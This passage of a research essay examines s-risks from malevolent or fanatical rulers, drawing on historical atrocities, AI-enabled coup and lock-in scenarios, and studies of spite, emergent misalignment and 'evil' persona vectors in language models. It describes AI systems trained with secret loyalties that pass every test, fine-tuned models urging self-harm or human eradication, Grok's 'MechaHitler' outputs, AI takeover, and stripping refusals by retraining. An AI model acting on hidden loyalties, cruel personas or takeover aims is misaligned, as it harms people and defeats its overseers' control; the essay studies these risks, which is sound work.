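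This research explains why a ruler chooses a method, but it takes many of his goals as given. A ruler who wants to abolish private farming will provoke resistance that a less ambitious one would not. Valentino himself traces the decision to kill to a small group of leaders and their aims. His account challenges the idea that atrocities come from popular hatred more than it challenges the idea that leaders' values matter.

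### Ordinary perpetrators

Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) is about the people who did the killing. In July 1942, about 500 German reserve policemen, many of them middle-aged men from Hamburg, were ordered to round up the Jews of Józefów, a village in Poland, send the men of working age to a labour camp, and shoot everyone else, including the women and children. Their commander, who was visibly distressed, said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. The policemen shot some 1,500 people that day. Only about a dozen men stepped out at first, but others found ways to stop once the shooting had begun, and Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of the men who had to shoot avoided it or asked to be excused.

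Browning emphasises conformity, deference to authority and the wish not to leave the killing to comrades. Daniel Goldhagen, in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), drew on much of the same testimony and concluded that the men killed because they shared a murderous hatred of Jews. The testimony cannot show which explanation is right, because it comes mostly from police interrogations in the 1960s, when admitting to hatred could have helped a prosecutor. On either account, though, most of the men were not psychopaths. If about 80% of a unit will kill, dark traits found in a few per cent of the population cannot be the main explanation.

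This finding reflects badly on human nature, but it does not make leaders less important. The policemen Browning studied did not decide that the Jews of Poland should die. If anything, his evidence suggests how much damage one malevolent or fanatical ruler can do, because he does not need followers who resemble him.

### The Mongols and the imbalance of power

In the online discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a commenter argued that conquest has always happened and that ideology often accompanies it without causing it. The Mongols of the thirteenth century tolerated many religions and did not consider their enemies evil, but they killed on an enormous scale because few others could resist their military method. The commenter explained Western colonialism in the same way. On this view, removing fanaticism would stop another Hitler but not another Genghis Khan, so the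 best protection is to give people the means to fight back against anyone stronger, whatever that person believes.

According to the essay, Genghis Khan came to believe that Heaven had granted him the right to rule the world, and he treated anyone who denied it as an enemy. The commenter thought this was weak evidence compared with the Mongols' religious tolerance. One of the authors also questioned whether an imbalance of power is dangerous in itself, since a much weaker side usually gives in quickly, while evenly matched rivals fight long wars. The author cited the period from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States had no equal and wars between states were rare.

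That example fits wars better than atrocities. In 1994, the Rwandan government and its supporters murdered more than half a million people in about a hundred days, and the wars in the Congo that followed led to vast numbers of deaths. The two sides of this argument are partly talking about different balances of power. Equal armies can make a long war more likely, but massacres require victims who cannot defend themselves. A single dominant state might therefore prevent wars between its neighbours and still leave minorities in those countries defenceless.

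The Mongols' behaviour mostly fits the author's other reply, that pure conquerors have no motive for endless torment. They often spared cities that submitted, and used massacres to frighten others into surrender. They also killed for revenge, as in 1221, when they slaughtered the people of Nishapur after an arrow from the city's walls killed Genghis Khan's son-in-law. But once a city's people were dead or obedient, the Mongols moved on. The lack of a motive for endless torment therefore distinguishes conquest fairly well from the worst s-risks.

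The commenter also argued, independently of the Mongol example, that an imbalance of power is dangerous even under a benevolent ruler, because the ruler's values may change or a successor may have worse ones. This is a strong reason to spread power out, whether the main danger is fanaticism, sadism or greed.

### Telling the causes apart

Character, ideology and circumstances probably interact, so dividing the blame among them can be misleading. Suppose the chance of a mass atrocity within ten years is 1% under an ordinary leader in calm times, 2% under a fanatic in calm times, 3% under an ordinary leader during a crisis, and 30% under a fanatic during a crisis. Replacing the fanatic with an ordinary leader would then reduce the risk by one percentage point in calm times and 27 points in a crisis. Estimates of how much leaders matter would therefore depend heavily on whether the countries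 studied were stable or, like Weimar Germany, in crisis.

Comparisons between countries rarely isolate a single cause. North and South Korea shared a language and history until 1945, but the South is now more than 20 times richer, and nearly half of northerners are malnourished. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* treats this as something close to a natural experiment on ideology. It answers the objection that institutions made the difference by arguing that Kim Il Sung and his ideology created the North's institutions. But the two states also had different rulers and foreign patrons, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of ideology from theirs. North Korea does show that death tolls can miss a great deal of suffering. The essay attributes only a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades to the regime, which keeps 26 million people in fear and runs camps where guards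 torture prisoners.

Character and ideology are the hardest pair to separate. Althaus and Baumann cite several studies in which people with dark traits were more likely to hold extreme views and support political violence, and Hitler, Stalin and Mao seem to have had both. Cases where one is much clearer than the other are more useful for telling them apart. Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda from 1971 to 1979, was notoriously cruel but had no grand ideology. His regime killed perhaps 300,000 people, about 3% of the population. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge had a very ambitious ideology, and about a fifth of the population died in less than four years, many from hunger and disease.

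Two countries are too few to establish a rule, but the contrast fits the suspicion that ideological conviction makes cruelty more systematic. Evidence about a leader's character can also be weak. Althaus and Baumann list Pol Pot, the Khmer Rouge leader, among the malevolent dictators, yet people who had known him as a teacher told his biographer David Chandler that he was gentle and courteous. He may have been a fairly ordinary man with a murderous ideology, or a callous man who controlled himself well enough to seem kind.

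## How advanced AI could remove the limits on a cruel ruler

Every tyrant in history depended on other people to rule and eventually died. No past case can show what a cruel ruler would do without either limit, so writers on the subject use hypothetical scenarios.

### What a scenario can establish

Buhler (2023), in *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe*, imagines a laboratory, AliceLab, that is close to building the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most mental work. He lists ways in which someone who values suffering or destruction for its own sake could gain control of such a system. That person might hold a senior post at AliceLab or a government office with power over it, break in from outside, or run a rival laboratory that finishes first, with or without stolen work. Someone with milder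 preferences could also cause such harm by attacking AliceLab's system so that it pursues the opposite of its original aims, for example misery instead of everyone's welfare.

A breakdown like this shows that the outcome is logically possible and which steps several paths share. Theft from AliceLab occurs in more than one of Buhler's branches, so better security would block more than one of them. The breakdown does not give a probability, however. A path with five steps, each 50% likely given the earlier ones, has only about a 3% chance of happening, but the chance that at least one of ten such independent paths happens is about 27%. People can therefore argue that the risk is low because each path has many steps, or high because there are many paths, but they don't know how likely the steps are or how many paths nobody has thought of.

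### What has held tyrants back

Soldiers and officials can refuse to obey. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled for 24 years, was dead within days. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the hardliners' coup collapsed.

Refusal has limited rulers less than these cases suggest. Most of the policemen Browning studied shot when told to. Althaus and his co-authors point out that domestic protest did not bring down the most totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed Hitler and the Khmer Rouge.

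A cruel ruler also needs many people to carry out orders. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or roughly one for every 180. At that ratio, watching the whole world would take some 44 million officers, who would need to be watched themselves. Killing also wears down the people who do it. In 1941 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, worried about what mass shootings were doing to the men who carried them out. Partly for that reason, the SS turned to gas to continue the killing.

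The table sets out how advanced AI could weaken each limit, and what might preserve it.

| Limit | How AI could weaken it | What might preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and officials | Machines do their work and obey one person | Developers train AI to refuse some orders |
| Rivals | Constant surveillance of everyone near the ruler | Rivals have AI as well |
| Foreign powers | A decisive military lead, or defences nobody can break | Several countries develop advanced AI at about the same time |
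| Death | Life extension, or AI that continues the ruler's policies | The technology may not work |
| The labour of cruelty | Machines watch and torture without tiring | Computing and energy still cost something |
| The need for a working population | AI produces the food, weapons and income | People keep legal or political power over the AI |

The last of these limits, a ruler's dependence on his subjects, gets less attention than coups do. A ruler who needs taxes, recruits and harvests has a reason to keep most of his subjects alive and fairly healthy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people will lose influence over states and economies as AI replaces their labour and thinking, because this weakens both explicit controls, such as voting, and implicit ones, such as the state's need for their work. This could happen without anyone intending harm,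 but a cruel ruler who came to power late in the process would face subjects with very little left to withhold. Governments funded by oil already depend less on their citizens' work. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, though it had strong institutions before it found oil.

### Seizing power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could take over a state, including an established democracy. In the most direct scenario, a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A general who receives an illegal order may stall, call a journalist or think about a future trial, but the AI system that replaces him will do none of this unless someone designed it to. The replacement might not look sinister at the time, since each step might save money or match a rival's army.

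The loyalty could also be secret. A senior person at an AI company might train a system that behaves normally in every test but serves him when it matters. If that system helped to design its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and a defence ministry could then unknowingly buy systems loyal to him.

Exclusive access to advanced AI is another danger. A company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research might pull far ahead of everyone else for a time. Its leaders would have the equivalent of an enormous staff of strategists, hackers and propagandists that nobody outside the company could match.

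Althaus and his co-authors suspect that malevolent and fanatical people would be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt such a coup, because AI could make one possible with little bloodshed and so tempt people who would never order a massacre. They worry more about how differently the two groups would act afterwards. A plotter also takes a risk that earlier ones did not, because using AI to replace the people who might stop him also removes those who might stop the AI. A system with aims of its own could then end up ruling in his place.

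Althaus and his co-authors think advanced AI could arrive by about 2030, which may leave little time to prepare. It could quickly replace analysts and clerks, but replacing guards and infantry would take longer because factories would have to build the robots. An international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI would address takeover by machines, but it would not rule out a dictator with an obedient robot army, since a human would still be in control.

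Small groups that want everyone dead but don't control a state are mainly a risk of mass death or extinction, and only indirectly an s-risk, because they have no use for lasting control over people. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to start a pandemic, and in 1995 it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground. Such a group might kill millions if AI helped it make a better pathogen.

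### Rule without an end

When Stalin died, his successors began emptying the camps within weeks. Althaus and Baumann imagine a dictator who avoids death by copying his mind into a computer (mind uploading), which could let him rule indefinitely.

His values might outlast him even without that. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider why earlier rulers failed to make their wishes permanent. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but one, and after his death Egyptians gradually returned to the old ones. Heirs lose interest in a founder's project, reinterpret it or have plans of their own. Computers can copy information exactly, so an institution run by AI could store its founder's goals in many places and compare the copies to correct any that changed. When a new situation made the goals unclear, it could consult a fresh copy of the original system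 or of the founder's mind. Finnveden and his colleagues think that such an institution, if it had enough force to defeat any challenger, could pursue the same goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

This is a strong claim. A regime with a 1% chance of collapse each year has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it must keep the yearly risk below about 1 in 1.4 million. No human institution has come near that. Past regimes may be a poor guide, because most ended through succession, revolt, invasion or a slow change of values, which AI might prevent. But a regime unlike any before it could also fail in some new way.

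*Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) describes other ways early choices could last. Whoever is in charge could design the beings who come next to share his values. Defence in space might also be so much easier than attack that the first to settle a region could keep it.

Lock-in also appeals more to fanatics, who want to prevent later generations from correcting them, than to people who are unsure of their values and so have a reason to allow correction. The people most eager to lock in the future may therefore be those whose values are worst suited to it.

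### Victims made of software

A ruler limited to living victims could torture only as many people as existed, and each would eventually die. Uploaded or artificial minds would remove both limits. Suppose a ruler tortured a million copies of one mind, running at a thousand times human speed. In one year the copies would suffer for a combined billion years, about 45 times as much as if everyone now alive suffered for a day.

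Nobody knows whether such minds could feel anything. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, drew a list of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and checked AI systems against it. They concluded that no system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. Their method assumes that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and people who think feeling requires a living body reject that assumption. A complete digital copy of a human brain would be a stronger candidate than a chatbot, since it would reproduce whatever pattern of activity accompanies pain in the original. The copy would suffer if that pattern is enough for pain, but might feel nothing if pain requires living tissue. If digital minds can't feel, the largest scenarios are limited to what a ruler could do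 to people and animals.

Uncertainty about whether simulated prisoners feel anything would not protect them. In the migraine experiment, sadists needed only to believe that someone was in pain, so a ruler like them might never try to find out.

### Obedient AI and a ruler's better self

Intent-aligned AI does what its controller wants, so it would not protect a cruel ruler's prisoners from him. They might even be safer if the AI misunderstood him. Some researchers have therefore considered AI that serves the wishes a person would have if he knew more and had thought longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called a version of this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

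A forum post from 2026, *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that reflection would soften even dictators. Its author thinks that much of their cruelty serves to keep them in power, so a ruler with nothing to fear could stop rigging elections and crushing rivals. He would still have friends and a sense of beauty that most people share. He might want to torture an old enemy forever, but he would have one victim, or perhaps thousands, while a vast civilisation flourished elsewhere. To outweigh that good, he would have to create trillions of new people to torture, and the author thinks very few minds would want this after reflection. The author is more than 90% confident that Putin would not do it.

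The author also doubts that such a ruler would cause mass suffering by accident, because a mind designed for a purpose other than suffering would probably lack the capacity for pain. Similarly, the most efficient way to produce meat would be to grow muscle without an animal. This argument gives some reason to doubt that suffering would arise as a by-product, but it doesn't apply to a ruler who wants to cause pain.

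Commenters were less hopeful. One knew high achievers who relish crushing other people's wills, which suggests that some people value domination for itself. Another considered a zealot who wants sinners to burn. If he wants this only because he thinks God does, he might stop wanting it on learning that there is no God. But if he has come to see hell as part of any just world, he would still want it. A third could easily picture somebody with no hatred or ideology torturing trillions of copies of a man as a joke, because it was the most absurdly evil thing anyone could do.

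A test proposed by one commenter helps distinguish sadists from fanatics: would someone still want a thing if it stopped feeling good? People stop watching a film they don't enjoy, but parents go on caring for a child even when it makes them miserable. The commenter thought dominating others was more like watching the film, so a sadist might accept the same pleasure without any victims, but did not want to risk the world on that guess. By the same test, a fanatic who considers punishment a duty is like the parent, and no substitute pleasure would satisfy him.

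Althaus and his co-authors doubt that reflection would change fanatics at all. They imagine the leader of a theocracy in 2040 who has overseen the torture and execution of thousands. To correct him, his AI would have to convince him that his heroes were mostly wrong and that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that aimed to keep him happy might spare him this and remake the world to fit his beliefs. If asked what sort of person he wanted to be, he might say he wanted to be more devout.

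The two sides have different procedures in mind. A ruler who had to face accurate information and had centuries to absorb it might well soften, because hatred often rests on false beliefs about the people hated. But if he could choose what to hear, he would probably choose information that confirmed what he already believed. And a ruler who already had an obedient AI would have to choose the procedure himself, before it had softened him.

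### Whether a human dictator could be worse than an AI

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI seizing the world would be less bad than a person doing so. He argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in people, whereas developers reward AI systems for being kind and can watch them far more closely. Anyone who seized the world would also be unlike the average person, and probably high in dark traits. He thinks a human is more likely than an AI to torture out of sadism or revenge. An AI with alien goals might waste the whole future without wanting anyone to suffer.

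He also gives reasons for doubt. If an AI takes over, its training has failed, and its other values may have gone wrong too. He answers that the failure may be limited to its willingness to accept human control. Future systems may also learn mainly from automatically graded tasks such as programming, which reward results rather than kindness. Finally, a ruler who already had everything would have less to gain from mistreating people.

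On the LessWrong forum, critics of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that almost no competent person wants humanity extinct, while an AI with unpredictable goals could easily kill everyone. One commenter replied that every conqueror so far has needed other people. Hitler protected his inner circle partly because he depended on it, the commenter argued, and might have killed nearly everybody if he'd had AI companions more obliging than any human. Another commenter objected that a ruler would keep some people alive, because most of what people want beyond physical comfort comes from other people. But this commenter included both love and terror among the things the ruler might want from them.

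Commenters also disagreed about how far a dictator's cruelty would extend. One thought that power-seekers rarely care what happens in other galaxies, so life might be bad near the ruler and good almost everywhere else. Another argued that people have many ugly opinions about how everyone should live, and that a power-seeker would more likely take distant galaxies than leave them to others.

Whether human or AI takeover is worse depends on how much worse a created hell is than extinction. Suppose a good future is worth 50, an empty one 0 and a hell −1,000. If human takeover has, to invent some probabilities, a 70% chance of a good future and a 2% chance of hell, its expected value is 35 − 20 = 15. If AI takeover has a 20% chance of a good future and a 0.1% chance of hell, its expected value is 10 − 1 = 9. But if the chance of hell under human takeover is 3% instead of 2%, the value of human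 takeover falls to 5. Someone can therefore believe that a human ruler would usually be better than an AI and still fear the human more. Davidson's case is strongest for people who worry mainly about the worst outcomes.

### A permanent 1%

Deliberately inflicted suffering could become enormous even if no one rules the world. Althaus and his co-authors think fanatical ideologies are more likely to die out than to conquer everything, but they take seriously a middle outcome in which fanatics permanently keep a small share of resources. Even one per cent of the Milky Way would include at least a billion stars.

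North Korea suggests how a cruel enclave could survive. Its economy is worth only about $30 billion, but its weapons deter invasion, and few people elsewhere would accept a war to free its population. States also tolerate brutal partners when they share an enemy, as Britain and the United States did with Stalin. If AI could suppress revolt, and if distance favoured defenders, such an enclave might last as long as its neighbours. Althaus and his co-authors cite a forecast from Metaculus, a prediction website, that gave a 74% chance that a world with transformative AI would have several powers rather than a single dominant one.

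Spreading power out involves a tradeoff between how likely malevolent rule is and how much harm it can do. Suppose any given ruler has a 5% chance of being malevolent. With one world ruler, there is a 5% chance that a malevolent person controls everything. With a hundred independent rulers, each controlling 1%, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one is malevolent. The expected share of power held by malevolent rulers is 5% either way, so dividing power turns a small risk of total disaster into a near certainty of a smaller one.

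Division reduces the expected suffering only if the other rulers restrain the cruel ones, or if people can leave. It could also make things worse, because a tyrant with compassionate neighbours could threaten to create victims unless they paid him, while a solitary tyrant has nobody to extort. A universal ban on torture, such as Althaus and his co-authors propose, would have to include a right to inspect every territory, and rulers would have to accept the ban before their defences became too strong to breach.

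### Reasons to expect less

Cruel regimes start at a disadvantage. Althaus and his co-authors estimate that liberal democracies control about 75% of the world's economic output. Fanatical regimes also weaken themselves, as Nazi Germany did when it drove out many of its best scientists and dismissed relativity as "Jewish physics". But a regime can be dogmatic about history and still have competent engineers, and it can steal technology, as the Soviet Union did to help build its nuclear weapons. The advantages of open societies also take decades to have an effect, so they would help little if someone gained a decisive lead within a year. They would also help little if someone seized power from inside a democracy.

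AI that refuses to help with coups or torture would restore something like the check that soldiers provide when they refuse orders. It might be more dependable than soldiers because every copy would refuse, but anyone able to retrain the system could also remove the refusal from every copy at once. Developers who want AI to accept human correction therefore have to decide whose correction it should accept.

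Perhaps also, hardly anyone capable of winning power wants endless mass suffering. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* includes the argument that inflicting it would take fanatical dedication, and that people this unbalanced do not survive in highly competitive positions. Hitler and Pol Pot are difficult cases for this view, because both won power and their fanaticism ruined them only after they had killed millions. Advanced AI might protect the next such ruler from the consequences of his mistakes.

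## Experiments on cruel and punitive behaviour in AI models

A cruel ruler could use obedient AI to inflict suffering deliberately. AI systems might also acquire spiteful or punitive aims of their own through training that nobody intended to have that effect. Or they could protect people by refusing to serve someone who is trying to seize power. Researchers can study both such aims and such refusals in today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, though future systems may behave differently.

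### Why training might reward spite

Althaus and Baumann suggested in 2020 that training could make AI systems malevolent, basing the idea on evolution rather than experiments. They reasoned that sadism and psychopathy presumably survive in people because they were sometimes useful, so similar tendencies might emerge in AI systems that learn by competing with one another.

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk define spite as a preference for frustrating what others want, held for its own sake at least under some conditions. They suspect that selecting AI systems by relative performance could encourage spite. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of options that shows how this could happen.

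| Option | Own points | Opponent's points | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 |

A system trained to earn points would learn to choose A, while one trained to finish as far ahead as possible would learn to choose D, which leaves both players worse off than any other option. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* warns that tournaments that award prizes by rank create this incentive. However, a system that learned to choose D might harm others only to win, and leave them alone when there was nothing to win.

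Macé and his colleagues suggest that developers filter out human feedback that rewards spite and avoid selecting systems by relative performance. One objection is that an AI without spite may be easier to exploit. They doubt that this risk outweighs the benefit, partly because rivals would first have to find out that the AI had changed.

Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, also written for the Center, lists spite, vengefulness and punitiveness (a tendency to punish wrongdoers disproportionately) among the properties that would make an AI system more likely to contribute to s-risks. Taylor expects technical remedies to help mainly with AI that doesn't do what its operator wants. An operator who wanted a vengeful AI would have no reason to apply them.

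### Malice from narrow training

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found evidence that a model can become malicious by accident. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The answers did not mention the security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers about a fifth of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity.

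The control conditions help explain this. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that models did not change in this way when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, which seems to have depended on the assistant in the examples harming someone who trusted it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. It also appeared when they rewarded a model for wrong answers without giving it examples to copy. Inside GPT-4o they found a feature, or pattern of activity, that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Fine-tuning on about 200 good examples also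 removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Their measure counts illegal or unethical advice as well as malicious intent, so a model can score high without any wish to hurt people.

Dark traits also seem to emerge together. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models to answer personality questionnaires as someone with dark traits would. Training on just 36 questions about Machiavellianism raised the models' approval of harmful acts from 22% to 54% in dilemmas where the act was wrong both in its consequences and on principle. The same training lowered their average from 4.64 to 2.39 on a five-point scale where low scores mean pleasure in other people's pain. Half of the training answers were "strongly disagree", so the models had not simply learned to agree with everything. But these results are questionnaire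 answers, and they do not show that a model feels pleasure or would act to obtain it.

Malicious tendencies can also pass from one model to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers and removed numbers with sinister associations. A second model trained on the remaining sequences sometimes gave malicious answers, provided that both had started as the same model. A developer training one model on another's output might therefore not notice the problem by reading the data.

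### How much models differ

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They measured each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

Shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model gave hostile answers to 10% of prompts before training and 55% afterwards, the shift would be 0.45 ÷ 0.9 = 0.5. The table gives average shifts for five of the eight models.

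| Model | All behaviours | Anti-human sentiment | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least, which is encouraging. However, Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left much of it untouched, so its result may be weak evidence about its character. Deception increased more consistently than hostility. On average, models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to eight questions from the original research but became more discriminatory on the larger test, so a short test for malice can miss other harmful changes.

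Researchers disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. One theory is that models learn many characters from human writing, and that bad examples strengthen the villains among them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made ordinary models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by strengthening a single feature. Training on human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers based on the same content did. Text about villains therefore seems to matter less than examples of villainous answers.

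Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the villain theory in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that the closer a question was to the training data in the original model's representations, the more evil the answer tended to be (an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness). They also found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one model to another. By contrast, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five most important internal components were the same in every fine-tuned model it examined. Developers could predict where malice will appear if Li and colleagues are right, but if the villain theory is right, a small fault in training could bring out cruelty in situations that nobody thought to test.

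### Measuring and steering "evil"

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues showed how to measure a trait such as evil inside a model. They had the model answer the same questions under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be helpful. As *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) explains, researchers then average the model's internal activity over each set of answers and subtract:

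Evil vector = average activity in evil answers − average activity in other answers

Adding this vector to the model's activity makes its answers more malicious, and subtracting it makes them less so. Developers can also use the vector to check whether training is making a model more malicious. PC Gamer's *Deliberately giving AI a dose of evil may make it less evil* describes a proposal to add the vector during training and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the malice, the model is less likely to learn it from bad examples in training.

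Steering works better for some traits than others. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that it worked badly for a "psychopathic" trait in one Llama model. It is also unclear whether a high evil score indicates malice, because a model can get one by describing a cruel character, as a novelist might. The scoring instructions in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) define an evil response as one that actively tries to make people suffer out of malice. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a steered model completed a sentence about a man called Alex who wanted revenge. Its description of a remorseless killer who tortures for fun scored 94.8 out of 100 for evil.

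### Spite and punishment in games

Games with points measure models' choices rather than their tone. Ramamoorthy and colleagues let eight models choose among options like those in the earlier table, told them whether they were ahead or behind, and let them revise their choices. Some models gave up their own points to reduce another model's advantage, while others maximised their own score. Telling the models who was ahead may have suggested to them that the aim was to win, so their choices are weak evidence of spite for its own sake.

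In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared 4,068 simulated participants, run on four models, with 1,017 people. Each watched one player divide 30 points with another, and could pay to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. People punished more often as the split became more unfair and less often as punishment became more expensive. The models began punishing heavily as soon as the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, and cost deterred them less than it did people. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for OpenAI's o3-mini as for people, and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1.

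Taking 16 points from someone for keeping one point too many looks punitive in Taylor's sense, but the game offered no milder penalty. The points the models spent were also imaginary, so it is unsurprising that they punished regardless of how many it took. All four models are old by now, and newer ones may be more lenient.

AI models punished or retaliated against other players in two studies, but neither result resembles a lasting grudge. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a four-player game like the one that revealed antisocial punishment in Athens and Muscat. It found that models punished the most generous player in the first round, before anyone could have given them cause for revenge. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), a model retaliated when its opponent broke off cooperation, but cooperated again once the opponent made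 amends.

### Cruel text and cruel aims

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and wrote violent sexual fantasies about a real person. xAI apologised and blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that included instructions not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. The episode shows that a few instructions can quickly make a widely used model abusive, but it is not evidence that Grok wanted anyone to suffer, since a system imitating hostile users would have written much the same.

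Taylor's definition of a goal helps to distinguish a model that pursues cruelty from one that only produces cruel text. A system has a goal if, across many situations, it chooses actions it expects to bring about a particular result. A model that pursued cruelty would therefore look for ways to cause suffering even when nobody had set a hostile tone, and would probably hide its aim when it expected punishment. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an AI assistant as something like a character in a story that the model is writing. On this view, cruel text may mean only that the character has changed.

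But a change of character can also affect what a model chooses. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose repeatedly between two tasks, and found an internal direction that predicted its choices. Harmful tasks normally scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones along this direction, but 1.15 points higher when a prompt told the model to be evil. The evil character apparently preferred harmful tasks, rather than just describing them in nastier words. The researchers found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the characters, so this preference for harm seems to last only as long as the role.

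Willingness to do pointless harm does not prove cruelty either. *The Pain Axis* (2026) describes models that chose harmful options, even with nothing to gain, when researchers strengthened a direction associated with pain. The models chose a harmful deletion over a harmless one, but they also chose to delete themselves, so the intervention may have disrupted their usual avoidance of harm rather than made them spiteful.

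A better test could borrow from the experiment in which sadistic students did boring work to hurt a stranger. It would check whether a model does extra work to cause harm in many unrelated settings, without instruction or reward. However, whether a model has sadistic values or is only playing a cruel character might make little difference to its victims, because a system that controlled prisons or weapons could do terrible harm in either case.

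### AI as a check on people

Some developers now tell their models not to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, absolutely forbids helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. Claude should judge legitimacy by considering whether the process is fair, the power remains accountable and the action is open. The document also condemns building hidden loyalties into AI systems. However, it covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says the rules do not fully apply to some specialised ones.

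The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is less direct about coups. It says nobody should use the company's models for torture, persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes.

Little published evidence shows whether models obey these rules. A useful test would give models pairs of similar requests, such as planning security for a lawful election and for one the president intends to cancel. A model should accept the first and refuse the second, because refusing both would make it useless to honest governments and accepting both would offer no protection.

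Such judgements partly depend on recognising bad motives, and models seem to attribute malice less often than people do. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compared how models and people rated the motives of a doctor who reports a colleague's fraud. Gemma 4 12B and four recent Claude models all rated the doctor's wish to harm the colleague lower than people did. When asked to give a character's motive in their own words for a similar story, people mentioned malice in 8.5% to 16.3% of answers, depending on how the character acted, and Gemma did so in at most 1%. When the story mentioned a grudge, Gemma mentioned malice in 55% to 93% of answers.

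Measurements of Gemma's internal activity suggested that it had hardly formed any suspicions, rather than that it was hiding them. People may be too cynical about whistleblowers, so their answers are not necessarily right. Still, someone planning a coup would hide his grudges, and a model that needs to be told about them might help him.

Fine-tuning on 36 questionnaire items was enough to make models much more willing to approve of harm, which suggests that retraining a model to drop its refusals would take little effort. Refusals are therefore more useful against people who can only send requests to a model than against those who own it.

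## How accurately tests could detect malevolent people

A test meant to keep malevolent people out of power has to work on candidates who know what it measures and badly want to pass. Althaus and Baumann call a measure manipulation-proof if such people cannot easily cheat on it. Candidates' scores would have to stay about the same however hard they tried to change them. The scores would also have to predict cruelty or exploitation outside the test. Height, for example, is impossible to fake but would be useless for this purpose. The test would also have to work on people with no criminal record and give the same result whoever administered it. Nobody has shown that any existing measure meets all these conditions.

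### Questionnaires

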